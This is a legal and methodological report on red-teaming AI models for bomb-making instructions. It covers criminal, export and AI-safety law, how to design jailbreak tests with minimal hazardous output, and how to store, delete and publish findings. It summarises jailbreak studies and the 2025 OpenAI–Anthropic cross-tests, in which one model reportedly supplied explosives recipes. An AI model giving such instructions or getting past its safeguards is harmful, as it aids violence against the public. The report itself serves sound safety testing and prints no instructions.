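California, New York, Illinois and Connecticut have passed laws on the most advanced AI models. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) reviewed them alongside other states' bills. The measures place their duties on large developers, which must, for example, publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks and report incidents. In New York, a company counts as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

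Disclose.io, which promotes legal protection for security researchers, found that none of the measures created a new offence or a safe harbour for researchers. Its review covered people who use AI models to look for flaws in other systems, but the four laws also give no safe harbour to people who test the models themselves.

The laws also largely leave out conventional explosives. California's applies to risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Its list of dangerous capabilities includes expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but not with conventional explosives. A developer can therefore comply with the law without testing whether its chatbot explains how to make a car bomb.

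The laws could make testing harder. Disclose.io argues that a developer with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks has another reason to refuse ambiguous requests, and usually no legal reason to check whether the user has permission. It presents this as an inference, since developers already refused such requests before the laws existed. An explosives tester could face the same problem if a developer responds to regulation by suspending accounts more readily.

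Connecticut's law partly protects cybersecurity testers. It defines a cyberattack as access "without authorization" or beyond the access granted, so an authorised test falls outside the definition. Disclose.io recommends this wording to other states but notes that it does not stop a developer from treating a test as misuse.

The same wording would not work well for explosives. Permission usually distinguishes a security test from a cyberattack, but bomb-making instructions are equally dangerous whether or not the model's owner agreed to the test. A safe harbour would also have to control what happens to the instructions.

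A state could protect authorised testers from prosecution and civil claims under its own law, but not from section 842(p) or the export rules, because states cannot waive federal law.

### Does a duty to test imply permission to keep the results?

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act (2024) applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which broadly means the most capable ones. Their developers must evaluate them, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing", to find and reduce those risks. The duty has applied since August 2025.

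A developer could argue that this duty must include permission to keep what the test produces. Legislators are unlikely to have required companies to commit a crime, and a company cannot document a test without keeping some record of it. EU law also generally takes priority over conflicting national law.

The argument works only if the two laws actually conflict. Article 55 does not mention explosives or require a company to obtain a complete set of instructions. A developer can often document the prompt, the score and a description of the answer, then delete the dangerous parts. If doing so complies with both laws, a court has no reason to set the criminal law aside.

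The Act places this duty on the developer. An employee or contractor who carries it out can use the argument, but an independent tester cannot claim to have been fulfilling the duty.

National law determines how much the duty helps. The duty fits well within Germany's exception for lawful professional duties, because the Act gives the employee's work a clear legal basis. Under a general rule in article 122-4 of France's *Code pénal*, people are not criminally liable for acts that legislation requires or authorises. A developer in Paris could rely on that rule for the test itself, but would find it harder to justify emailing complete instructions to people who did not need them, and distribution is what the French bomb-making offence punishes.

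The Act is not part of UK law, but a company that tests a model in London in order to sell it in the EU could cite the duty as evidence of a reasonable excuse under section 58.

#### What the Code of Practice promises outside testers

In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice to help developers comply with the Act. Its safety chapter requires signatories to always assess four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Ordinary explosives are not on the list. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, but an isolated set of bomb-making instructions may be too small in scale to count as one.

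The Code goes further than the Act in supporting outside testers. Signatories must use qualified independent evaluators before releasing a model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they search properly and cannot find anyone suitable. After release, they must give enough independent evaluators suitable access free of charge.

Signatories also promise not to take "legal or technical retaliation" against these post-release evaluators for testing a model or publishing findings. The evaluators must:

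- avoid deliberately disrupting the service;
- protect confidential user data;
- avoid deliberately using their access in ways that create a significant risk to public safety;
- not use their findings to threaten anyone;
- follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days.

This covers both the lawsuits and the account suspensions that Longpre and colleagues wanted companies to give up. It is also more than a purely private promise, because signatories use the Code to show regulators that they comply with the Act. But it protects evaluators only from the companies that signed, and Meta refused to sign. No prosecutor is a party to it, so it does not protect evaluators from criminal charges.

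The UK could soon face the same question. Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers impose duties on AI services to deal with illegal AI-generated content, including terrorism content. Ministers must report to Parliament on their progress by 31 December 2026 unless they have already put forward draft regulations.

Those duties could include assessing the risk that people will use a chatbot to commit offences such as the one in section 58. An Act might then give developers a legal reason to test for explosives instructions even though its testing defence does not cover such tests. The new power lets ministers amend the Online Safety Act, not the Terrorism Act, so they could not use it to create a defence to section 58. The duty would still be strong evidence that a developer's test was reasonable.

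### Government testers and their contractors

Government testers have better evidence of a proper purpose than anyone else, but they have no general immunity from criminal law. Their authority to do the work, their access to a model and their defence to a criminal charge can each come from a different source.

#### The United Kingdom

Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) that AISI had more than 100 technical specialists. He said the government had been talking to developers and the US government to keep AISI's pre-release access to powerful models. AISI was then testing several new models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

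AISI needed those talks because its access to models depends largely on cooperation. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relays a Telegraph report that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to give AISI early access, then dropped the request. Neither the request nor its withdrawal changed AISI's position under British criminal law. AISI could still have its excuse for keeping old results after losing access to a model, and new access would not necessarily bring a new defence.

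AISI staff who obtain bomb-making instructions can rely on the reasonable-excuse defence in section 58. The reasoning about official authority in *R v AY* should help a civil servant whose job is to test AI. A prosecution for properly conducted work is very unlikely.

Parliament has sometimes given officials clearer protection. The Home Office's factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), notes that Ofcom and the intelligence agencies have their own defences to the offence covering child sexual abuse image generators. AISI has no defence of its own. According to the Home Office memorandum, ministers could use the technology testing defence to authorise someone within a government department, which suggests that government testers are not all immune already.

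In the UK, the police, intelligence agencies and some other public bodies can also authorise crimes by undercover agents, known in law as "covert human intelligence sources", and valid authorisation makes the conduct lawful. But such a source has to form or use a relationship with another person for a covert purpose. An official who deceives a chatbot has no such relationship, so this power does not fit ordinary red-teaming. It could be relevant if an undercover officer obtained a chatbot's instructions while investigating a human suspect.

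In October 2026, the government proposed another route to testing, an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026), a critic of the proposal, argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their systems and make them run tests themselves. She says it would apply to models that organisations such as energy companies and data centres depend on. A power to demand tests would make AISI less reliant on goodwill in those cases, but it would not by itself give the people who run the tests a defence to section 58.

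Contractors for AISI are in a similar legal position to its staff, but they have to show that their work was part of the government's project. A signed contract that specifically covers explosives is strong evidence of this, but a department's signature does not make it a state permit, because no statute gives AISI the power to exempt people from section 58.

#### The United States

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tests models under agreements with their developers. Like GAO's auditors, its staff need no special defence to section 842(p) for ordinary work, because they lack the intent or knowledge the offence requires.

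Federal courts also recognise a "public authority" defence for people who act on the government's behalf in ways that would otherwise be criminal. It normally works only if the official who approved the conduct had the legal power to do so. A project manager who approves a contractor's work by email, for example, may have the power to buy testing services but not to authorise a crime. A related defence can protect someone who reasonably relied on an official's assurance that the conduct was legal, but courts apply it narrowly.

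The clearest American protection for government testers is in the export rules, which apply even to testers with no violent intent. Both the ITAR and the EAR exempt some transfers by US government agencies, and in some cases by contractors working for them. A contractor should check which exemption applies and get the agency's written direction before sending controlled instructions to a foreign specialist. If the contractor later shows the same file to that specialist for a private client, the government exemption no longer applies and the contractor may need a licence.

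## Running the test and storing its outputs

A government contractor and a hobbyist should run an explosives test in much the same way. The law mostly attaches to instructional material and what people do with it, so a red team that obtains less of it, shows it to fewer people and deletes it sooner has less to justify. The work has five steps, and each bears on a different legal question:

1. Write down the purpose. This is evidence of the mental element in the United States and Australia, and of a reasonable excuse in the UK.
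2. Choose the least hazardous test that answers the question. This limits what the team produces and makes its excuse for having the text more reasonable.
3. Limit who sees the outputs. This reduces distribution, which section 842(p) and the French offence cover, and the risk of exporting controlled technical data to a foreign colleague.
4. Grade the outputs. Once an expert confirms that an answer would work, the team can no longer deny knowing what it has.
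5. Redact or destroy the text. This ends possession, the conduct that section 58 and New Zealand's censorship law punish.

### Writing down the purpose

The plan should begin with the question the test has to answer, because that determines how much dangerous text the team needs. A developer that wants to know whether a new model refuses more often than the old one may need only a count of refusals. If it wants to know whether the answers would help a bomb-maker, someone has to read some of them.

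The plan should also name the participants, list any invented characters, limit the number of complete answers and set a deletion date. The team can attach the developer's authorisation letter. The team should send a dated copy of the plan to someone outside the team, such as an ethics committee, before the first prompt, because a prosecutor can easily dispute the date of a file on the tester's own laptop.

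Investigators may see a tester's prompts before they see the test plan, and they already use chat logs to show intent. Tech Policy Press' *When conversations with AI become evidence* describes an 18-year-old in Virginia, convicted of murder, who had asked Snapchat's chatbot about shooting people on his property. Investigators have also obtained a federal warrant that required OpenAI to search for an unknown user by the wording of prompts, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *Gen AI Chats Becoming Evidence*. A similar search could lead police to a tester who had typed an invented threat.

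British universities have dealt with a similar problem for years because some of their staff study terrorist manuals. Universities UK's *Oversight of security-sensitive research material in UK universities*, which cites section 58, recommends training for the ethics and IT officers who handle such projects. The University of Cambridge's *Guidelines for accessing potentially security-sensitive research material* advise researchers to use the university's network and computers, which helps show that the work is legitimate. The University of Essex's *Registration process of security sensitive research materials* adds that any police enquiry then reaches the institution first. A company can get the same benefit by testing only from dedicated accounts on its own network.

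### Choosing the least hazardous test

A team can test a safeguard against bomb-making requests in five main ways. A "cleared" expert here means a specialist whom the team has vetted and named in the plan, whether or not they hold a government security clearance.

| Method | Instructional material the team obtains | Main loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Counting refusals | Complete answers, which a script can discard unread | Counts useless answers as failures and misses some refusals |
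| Stopping generation early | Openings only | Misses answers that start with a warning and then comply |
| Harmless substitute tasks | None | Skill at maths or biology may not match skill with explosives |
| Automatic grading | Complete answers, which people need not read | The result depends heavily on the grader |
| Reading by a cleared expert | Complete answers, some of them confirmed as workable | Small samples, and experts can disagree |

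#### Counting refusals

The simplest way to score the outputs is with a script that searches for refusal phrases, such as an apology, and counts every reply without one as a failure of the safeguard. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) criticised this approach because a model can avoid refusing and still provide nothing useful.

A jailbreak's measured success rate can depend heavily on how success is defined. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight jailbreak methods on three open-weight models. One method succeeded 96% of the time when success meant the absence of refusal phrases, but 2.7% of the time when another model scored how specific and convincing the answers were. On one of the models, 31 of the 50 final answers just translated the request back into English.

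Phrase-matching also misses real refusals. In *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026), it missed between 7% and about 30% of them, depending on the model version. The error was largest for the versions that seemed to refuse least, so this method can mislead even a developer that only wants to compare two versions.

A single refusal is also weak evidence that a safeguard will stop a persistent user. If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting past the safeguard, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 90 attempts is 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or about 60%. Nguyen and colleagues sent each of 50 unchanged requests to an older model, Llama 2, 100 times. By their stricter grader's count, half of the requests got a harmful answer at least once.

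Repeating a prompt is good scientific practice, but each repeat may add another set of instructions to the log. The plan should require testers to stop repeating a prompt once it has produced one usable answer, unless the test is meant to measure how often the safeguard fails.

#### Stopping generation early

A tester can cut off each answer after a sentence or two, which is usually enough to show whether the model has agreed to help. An answer that short is much less likely to give a terrorist practical assistance, so stopping there may keep most of the outputs outside section 58.

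A team that stops answers early may miss cases where the model warns the user first and complies later. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) first measured a defence over 64 tokens, which are words or parts of words. When the answers ran to 256 tokens, the attack success rate rose to 17.5% for one kind of attack and 55% for another, although most of the longer answers were incoherent. Teams that stop early should let a few apparent refusals run to the end as a check.

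#### Harmless substitute tasks

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided dangerous text altogether. They reasoned that even a human grader needs considerable expertise to judge a bomb design, whereas anyone can check a maths answer. They made models refuse maths and biology questions, used jailbreaks to get past the refusals and then checked whether the answers were correct. They call the loss of accuracy the "jailbreak tax":

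jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) ÷ normal accuracy

If a model normally gets 80% of the questions right but only 60% after a jailbreak, the jailbreak tax is 25%. Some jailbreaks barely reduce accuracy, while one reduced accuracy in maths by up to 92%.

The higher figure should not reassure developers much. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's models with 28 jailbreaks and found that the average loss in performance fell from 33.1% in Haiku 4.5 to 7.7% in the much stronger Opus 4.6. Testers of a strong model should therefore assume that an answer which gets past the safeguard is about as good as the model's ordinary work.

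Substitutes such as maths questions are the safest choice legally, because a file of maths answers breaks no explosives law in any country. They work well for testing a safeguard's general strength, but they cannot show whether the developer has trained the model to recognise requests about explosives or whether its answers to those requests would be correct.

#### Automatic grading

A second model can sort the answers so that people see only a few. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) gave the same 900 answers to eight automatic graders. The graders' estimates of the share that were not refusals ranged from 38% to 61%, but their estimates of the share that actually complied ranged from 1% to 25%. On another set of 900, one grader found no compliant answers yet agreed with the reference grader on 78% of the set, mainly because most answers were obvious refusals.

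The worst graders were small models that researchers often run on their own machines. Sending the answers to a larger model on another company's servers creates a legal difficulty, because it shares them with that company, possibly in another country. A team can sometimes avoid this without losing accuracy, since the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, which a team can run itself, did not have the same fault. Bin Safi also recommends reporting how many answers a grader puts in each category, which takes no extra work and would have shown that one grader never marked an answer as compliant.

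Graders can be too strict as well as too lenient. In *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, a person checked 56 answers that an automatic judge had labelled unsafe and found that only 39 contained harmful help.

#### Reading by a cleared expert

An expert's judgement is the best evidence of whether instructions would work, and it sometimes corrects an automatic score. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's researchers manually reviewed high-scoring jailbreaks and found that many of the answers contained the right terms but too little context for anyone to act on them.

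*Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* (2024) tested defences against explosives requests and used no automatic grader. The researchers discarded answers with common refusal phrases, used a list of alarming words to find the most likely failures, and reviewed those first. This saves reading, but it can miss a dangerous answer that uses none of the listed words, so the expert should also read a small random sample.

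Human raters also disagree with each other. In Bin Safi's study, pairs of raters agreed on 79% to 85% of the answers they both read. A second expert would make the grades more reliable but would also give one more person access to the instructions. A second opinion on only the doubtful answers is usually enough.

For most teams, the best design combines substitutes and early stopping for most prompts, an automatic grader on the team's own machine, and an expert for a small sample.

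### Storing what remains

Testers should never keep research on explosives with their ordinary files. Durham University's *Policy on research involving terrorist or violent extremist materials* bars researchers from keeping such material on personal computers, in personal cloud storage or on Microsoft OneDrive. The University of Essex also rules out ordinary university computers and drives, and gives each registered researcher a separate secure drive. A red team should follow these rules and turn off automatic syncing before the test begins.

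The rest of the arrangements should cover the following points.

- **Encryption.** This protects the files if someone steals the drive. It does not protect a tester from investigators, because the UK police can obtain a notice requiring a person to hand over a key, and refusing is a crime.
- **Separate access.** The person who runs the server should not have the key, and the people who write prompts rarely need to open the graded answers. Ministry of Defence's *Defence research security* distinguishes the need to know from the need to hold. An expert may need to read an answer on the team's screen but not to take a copy home.
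- **Access logs.** These should record who opened which file and when. The team should check that its monitoring software is not also saving the text, since that would create another copy that nobody remembers to delete.
- **Cloud location.** The team should know which country its server is in and who administers it. US export rules generally do not treat storing unclassified data abroad as an export if the sender encrypts it end to end to a set standard and keeps it out of certain countries.
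- **Backups.** The simplest solution is to exclude the folder from backups. Otherwise, the team can encrypt it with its own key and later destroy every copy of that key, which makes the backups unreadable.

Storing outputs in a foreign data centre offers little protection from an investigation. Since 18 August 2026, authorities in 26 EU countries have been able to send orders directly to a cloud provider's EU representative, where national arrangements allow. The provider has ten days to produce the data, or eight hours in an emergency, according to ComplexDiscovery.

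Each complete answer needs its own deletion date, tied to a reason such as "until the developer confirms the repair". After deletion, someone should sign a record that lists the files, where every copy was, who deleted them and who checked. English courts have held, in a case about illegal images, that people do not possess deleted files they can no longer recover. The check matters because a tester who can still restore the files from a backup cannot safely rely on that ruling.

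### Deleting the text but keeping the evidence

A tester accused of collecting bomb-making instructions will want to show what the test was for and how it ran. Deleting the stored files can destroy the best evidence of both.

The US Department of Justice has given companies another reason to keep records. On 3 December 2026, it announced guidance on how prosecutors should assess compliance programmes at companies that develop or use AI (Department of Justice, 2026). According to Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI*, prosecutors will ask whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what people told the AI system to do and what it did. They will also ask whether it was reasonable to choose "zero data retention", under which the model's provider does not store prompts and answers.

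That arrangement is attractive for an explosives test because it removes a copy the tester cannot control. The guidance does not forbid it. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, notes that the guidance imposes no new legal duties and requires no particular way of keeping records. A red team that uses zero data retention and keeps its own scores and descriptions should be able to give a reliable account of the test without keeping the instructions.

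Other rules can limit deletion:

- US federal agencies must keep material that counts as a record. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026) explains how that definition applies to AI inputs, outputs and audit trails, so a government tester should ask the agency's records officer before setting a deletion date.
- Developers of the most capable models must document their adversarial testing under the EU's AI Act, though redacted records may be enough.
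- California, New York and Illinois require developers to report certain safety incidents but do not specify what evidence they must keep, as LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out.

A practical approach is to keep two sets of files. The evidence file contains the plan, approvals, prompts, model versions, scores, redacted answers, access logs and deletion records. The hazard file contains only the complete answers. The team deletes the hazard file within weeks but keeps the evidence file for years, because federal prosecutors normally have five years to bring a charge and English law sets no time limit for a Crown Court trial under section 58. The evidence file still needs restricted access, since effective prompts could help someone else obtain the instructions.

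Before deleting an answer, the team can record its hash, a short code calculated from the exact text. Nobody can turn the hash back into the instructions. If the developer still has the original in its logs, an investigator can recalculate the hash and confirm that the team graded that answer. If no other copy exists, the hash proves very little.

The team should stop deleting records as soon as it learns of an investigation or a likely lawsuit. In the United States, destroying a record to obstruct a federal investigation carries up to 20 years in prison, even if the investigation has not started. In England, destroying it could amount to perverting the course of justice. A lawyer can then help arrange for the police or a court to take the hazard file. Until they do, preserving evidence on legal advice should be a strong excuse for keeping it.

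Testers may also lack control over the evidence. The law firm Jones Walker warns that a vendor's terms can leave a customer unable to retrieve prompts, outputs or logs. A team should export the records it needs at the end of each day, in case the vendor suspends its account and cuts off access.

### What legal privilege can protect

Legal privilege lets a client withhold confidential communications made to get a lawyer's advice. Companies may want it for red-teaming because a report of a fault could later show that they knew about it. Law firms offer red-teaming. DLA Piper's *Legal red teaming, one year in* (2025) describes tests that look specifically for legal risks.

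US federal courts would probably recognise privilege if a lawyer directed the test in order to give legal advice and the company restricted access to the results, according to Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke in *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*. No court had ruled directly on the question when they wrote. Most courts look for the main purpose of a communication, so copying a lawyer into an email about routine quality control does not make the email privileged.

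One proposal is to separate legal tests from business tests, as the retailer Target did when it investigated a data breach. This is sensible for copyright or discrimination, but for explosives it would mean that two teams generate bomb-making instructions instead of one. It would be safer for the lawyers to work from the business team's scores and redacted answers, even if that leaves the underlying test unprotected by legal privilege.

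Privilege is also easy to lose, because giving a regulator or the public even a summary can waive it for related documents. Courts do not let a company disclose the helpful parts and withhold the rest, so a tester who expects to use the plan as proof of good faith should keep it out of the privileged file from the start. The facts are never privileged, so the other side can still question employees about what the model produced.

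Testers should not ask a chatbot for legal advice about their files. In *U.S. v. Heppner*, a federal court ruled in February 2026 that an executive's exchanges with an AI chatbot were not privileged, according to HaystackID (2026).

Legal privilege limits who can demand to see a communication, but it does not make it lawful to possess a document. Attaching a model's answer to an email asking for legal advice does not make the answer itself privileged, and it gives the lawyer a copy too. In the UK, both the tester and the lawyer would then need a reasonable excuse for having it, so the tester should describe the answer first and let the lawyer decide whether to see it.

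### An example with 300 prompts

Suppose a developer has its red team write 300 prompts to test whether its new model gives usable help with explosive devices. Published studies use similar numbers. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), for instance, used 300 harmful prompts across ten subjects, with answers of up to 256 tokens and a list of about 30 refusal phrases. The results below are invented but fall within the ranges Bin Safi found.

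In a broad design, all 300 prompts concern explosives, and the team lets the model finish every answer. The model answers 120 of the prompts. An expert reads all 120 answers and finds that 48 contain instructions that would work. The team saves everything in the project folder, which the company keeps for two years.

In a narrow design, the team replaces 200 of the prompts with harmless substitutes and leaves 100 about explosives. The model starts to answer 40 of those 100, and the team stops every reply after the opening. Because the developer controls the model, the developer can continue ten of the 40 answers, chosen at random, and five apparent refusals. The expert reads these 15 outputs and finds four usable sets of instructions, all among the ten answers. These four reveal two faults, so the team keeps one example of each for 30 days while engineers repair the safeguard.

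| | Broad design | Narrow design |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts about explosives | 300 | 100 |
| Explosives prompts answered, as a share of all 300 | 120 (40%) | 40 (13%), openings only |
| Complete outputs the expert reads | 120 | 15 |
| Usable instructions found | 48 | 4 |
| Complete outputs kept after grading | 120 | 2 |
| How long the team keeps them | Two years | 30 days |

The narrow design gives a much less precise result. In both designs, 40% of the answers the expert read were usable. With 120 answers, the 95% confidence interval, a standard measure of uncertainty, runs from about 31% to 49%. With the narrow design's ten, it runs from about 12% to 74%. Reading 30 of the 40 answers would narrow it to roughly 23% to 59%, but it would also mean about eight more usable sets of instructions.

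Whether it is worth reading more answers depends on the question in the test plan. Four usable answers are enough to show that the safeguard fails, so the engineers can start fixing it. A developer deciding whether the failure rate is low enough for release may have good reason to read more.

A single workable answer can support a charge under section 58, so a British team using the narrow design could still be charged. But it can explain why it has each of its two documents, whereas a team using the broad design would have to explain 48 usable ones, most of which it had no reason to keep after grading. If the repair takes longer than 30 days, someone should record why the team still needs the two examples and set a new date before the old one passes.

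## Reporting and publishing the results

A red team usually doesn't have to share bomb-making instructions to prove that a model writes them. How much it has to show and the legal risk both depend on who will read the report.

| Reader | What makes the finding credible | What the tester can leave out | Main legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Prompt, model version, settings and time of the test | The answer, if engineers can find or reproduce it | Sending controlled technical data abroad; breaking the agreed reporting terms |
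| Regulator or government institute | Method, scores, a signed expert opinion and the developer's reply | The answer, and usually the exact prompts | Misleading an official; breaching confidentiality |
| Public | Sample size, test conditions, definition of success, grading errors and redacted examples | The answer, the prompts that worked and any marking scheme that lists the steps | Unknown readers; removal by the website that hosts the paper |

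### Telling the developer

With a closed model, the tester can report the account name and the exact time, which should let engineers find the conversation in their own logs. The tester then doesn't have to send a copy, and so avoids distributing the instructions in France or exporting them to a foreign engineer. If the developer keeps no logs, the tester can send the prompt and say how many attempts it took. The tester has a good reason to send the model's answer only if the engineers cannot reproduce it, and then only to a named person through an encrypted channel.

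These details also make a report harder to dismiss. A log reference and a version number would help answer the objections Anthropic and Google raised to GAO's results.

Some researchers do not tell the developer at all. *ADVERSA* (2026) tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and its author notified none of the companies because the successful techniques were already widely known. The author also withheld the exact prompts because they could help attackers. These decisions are hard to reconcile. If the exact wording would help an attacker who already knows the general technique, it would help the developer too, and sending a private email takes almost no effort. In tests involving explosives, reporting promptly also gives the tester good evidence of why they had the instructions.

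### Telling a regulator or government institute

Independent testers generally have no duty to report a weak safeguard to a regulator, because American state laws on AI incidents put that duty on developers. A tester may still want to alert a regulator if the developer ignores a report sent to them or if several companies' models have the same fault.

Officials need to know how serious and widespread the problem is, and the instructions themselves rarely help with that. A signed statement from an explosives expert, with the expert's qualifications and method, is more useful. Officials who doubt the statement can inspect the model's answer on the tester's screen or repeat the test themselves. The tester should ask officials before sending them anything, because criminal law and export rules still apply when the recipient is a government. Export rules can matter even between allies, since the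 UK's AI Security Institute is a foreign recipient for an American tester.

In the United States, knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is a crime. An honest mistake is not a crime, but a tester should not present a score from an automatic grader as proof of a working bomb design. Nguyen and colleagues warn that such scores measure whether an answer meets a set criterion, not whether it could help someone cause harm.

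Documents sent to a public body may also be subject to freedom-of-information requests. Exemptions for security or law enforcement would probably cover bomb-making instructions, but it is safer not to send them. A tester working under a developer's terms should check that the terms allow reports to regulators, because a rule against telling third parties may not exempt officials.

### What researchers publish

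Testers used to publish very little about this kind of work. Before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI asked outside specialists to look for dangerous abilities. One of them spent about ten hours testing, mostly on a version without the usual safety measures. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do* (2023), neither OpenAI's system card, which describes the model's safety tests, nor the experts the Bulletin contacted gave details of the specific tests. Readers therefore had to trust OpenAI's conclusions.

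Recent research papers explain their methods much more fully. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a benchmark in English and Korean that covers explosives among other threats, pairs each of its 1,235 harmful tasks with a harmless request that uses similar words. Without the harmless requests, a model that refused everything would look perfectly safe.

*Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (2025) used 180 pairs from an earlier benchmark, covering chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats. It added 200 new prompts, 50 for each category except explosives. Reporting only a single total would have hidden from readers that none of the new prompts covered explosives.

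Marking schemes need more care. *ROK-FORTRESS*, for example, scores each answer against up to seven yes-or-no items. A scheme that lists what a correct answer about explosives must contain may itself be instructional material. Publishing it can also distort later tests, because testers could earn high scores with the right keywords alone, as some did in *Constitutional Classifiers*. A paper can report how many items it used and what kind of knowledge they tested without printing the items.

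#### Release on request

*ADVERSA* offers a compromise between publishing everything and publishing only scores. It describes its successful techniques in general terms and invites researchers who want to replicate the work to ask its author for the full material. It also withholds the descriptions of two test objectives but offers summaries to "verified AI safety researchers".

Releasing material only on request lets the tester control who receives it, but it also means the tester knows who the recipient is, and that person's stated plans matter under section 842(p). The tester should therefore check who is asking, why and from which country. For explosives, the tester should normally share the prompts and scores but not the model's answers.

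#### What reviewers and journals require

There is little evidence that reviewers or journals make authors redact dangerous outputs. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) reported that researchers had no shared norms for releasing red-team findings. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, uses a checklist to ask authors whether they describe safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse, but the checklist does not set a rule for redacting bomb-making instructions.

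The best figures on withholding research material come from cybersecurity. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) reviewed 54 papers about AI agents that carry out hacking tasks and found that half withheld their code or prompts. Of the peer-reviewed papers, 40% released such material, compared with 68% of the preprints, which are papers shared without peer review. Reviewers may encourage caution, or cautious authors may be more likely to submit to journals and conferences. All the papers that reported coordinating disclosure with affected companies, or that released material conditionally, were preprints.

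The review also found no other concrete protective step in the papers that withheld code or prompts. An explosives paper would have the same weakness if the researchers deleted its dangerous passages but never told the developer.

### The 2025 tests by OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's publicly released models. Both companies agreed to relax some external safeguards, such as filters, that would have interfered with the tests. They published their findings in August.

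Anthropic's half, listed on its *Alignment Science Blog*, produced the explosives findings. According to The Guardian's *ChatGPT offered bomb recipes and hacking tips during safety tests* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave researchers explosives recipes and detailed advice on attacking sports venues. Anthropic said that such answers took little effort to get, and that OpenAI's models were "more permissive than we would expect" with clearly harmful requests.

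The newspaper described the answers by category without printing the recipes, but readers could still see that the model had gone well beyond general chemistry. The headline named ChatGPT, although the tests bypassed some protections that ordinary ChatGPT users would have faced. The article explained this, and Anthropic accepted that safeguards outside the model might block many of the misuses it had found. A tester should put the test conditions in the same sentence as the main result, because journalists may not have room for a separate explanation.

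In one test, OpenAI (2025) put 60 forbidden questions to each model in about 20 variations, or roughly 1,200 prompts per model. To show how safeguards failed, it published long answers on less dangerous subjects, such as how restaurants had cheated hygiene inspections. A red team testing for explosives instructions can do the same if the same weakness affects both subjects, but it still needs an expert's opinion to show that the explosives answers would work.

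OpenAI also published examples of its automatic grader's mistakes. In one, the grader counted an answer as a failure even though the model had redirected the user to lawful advice. After checking many such cases by hand, OpenAI concluded that grading errors explained most of the apparent gap between Anthropic's models and its own reasoning models. Publishing these errors made the report more credible without revealing any dangerous instructions.

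The two companies are competitors and had agreed to the exchange, so it was not independent testing. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 before the results came out and said the new model resisted misuse better. Publishing after the launch probably made the findings less useful to attackers, but it also reduced the pressure on OpenAI to fix the older models.

### How a lawful paper can disappear

A website can remove a paper even if its author has committed no crime, because the First Amendment does not require private companies to host anything. Companies with users in Europe must also follow European removal rules, even if the companies are based elsewhere.

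#### The EU's one-hour rule

*Regulation (EU) 2021/784* (2021), which has applied since June 2022, lets national authorities order a hosting service to remove terrorist content, or block access to it throughout the EU, within one hour. A service that has never received an order from that authority normally gets 12 hours' notice of the procedure. A service that persistently fails to comply can be fined up to 4% of its worldwide turnover.

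Terrorist content includes instructions for making or using explosives "for the purpose of committing or contributing to" a terrorist offence. Material published for research, education or journalism, or to counter terrorism, is exempt. The authorities must assess its "true purpose", so labelling it as research is not enough. A genuine benchmark paper should be exempt, but the exemption does not protect its author from criminal charges under national law.

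The regulation covers only material available to a potentially unlimited number of people. That includes material on a site that automatically admits anyone who registers, but not on one where a person decides whom to admit. It also excludes emails and private messages. A research group that vets each reader can therefore avoid a removal order, but must still comply with the criminal and export laws that apply to sharing.

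Authorities use removal orders in practice. Ecorys, a consultancy that evaluated the Dutch system, counted about 330 orders in 2024 and 2025, and hosts obeyed almost all of them within the hour. That figure does not show how many orders, if any, concerned research.

*Regulating online terrorist content* (2026), an interview study by the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA), found that most experts wanted a clearer definition of terrorist content, including most of those who worked for the authorities. They had little experience of applying the research exemption. Some recalled websites removing terrorism researchers' work, though not under the regulation the study examined. One expert thought that some academics could be at greater risk because of their names or the languages they wrote in.

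Officials also told the agency that they avoided acting against educational sites they knew. A paper is therefore probably safer in a university archive than on an anonymous file-sharing site.

#### Platform duties in the UK

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires services that carry users' posts to have systems for swiftly removing illegal content once they know about it. Under Ofcom's *Illegal Content Judgements Guidance* (2026), a service should judge content illegal if it has reasonable grounds to infer that someone has committed an offence and no reasonable grounds to infer a defence. This is a much lower standard than a criminal court applies, and Ofcom says that a service's decision has no criminal implications for the user.

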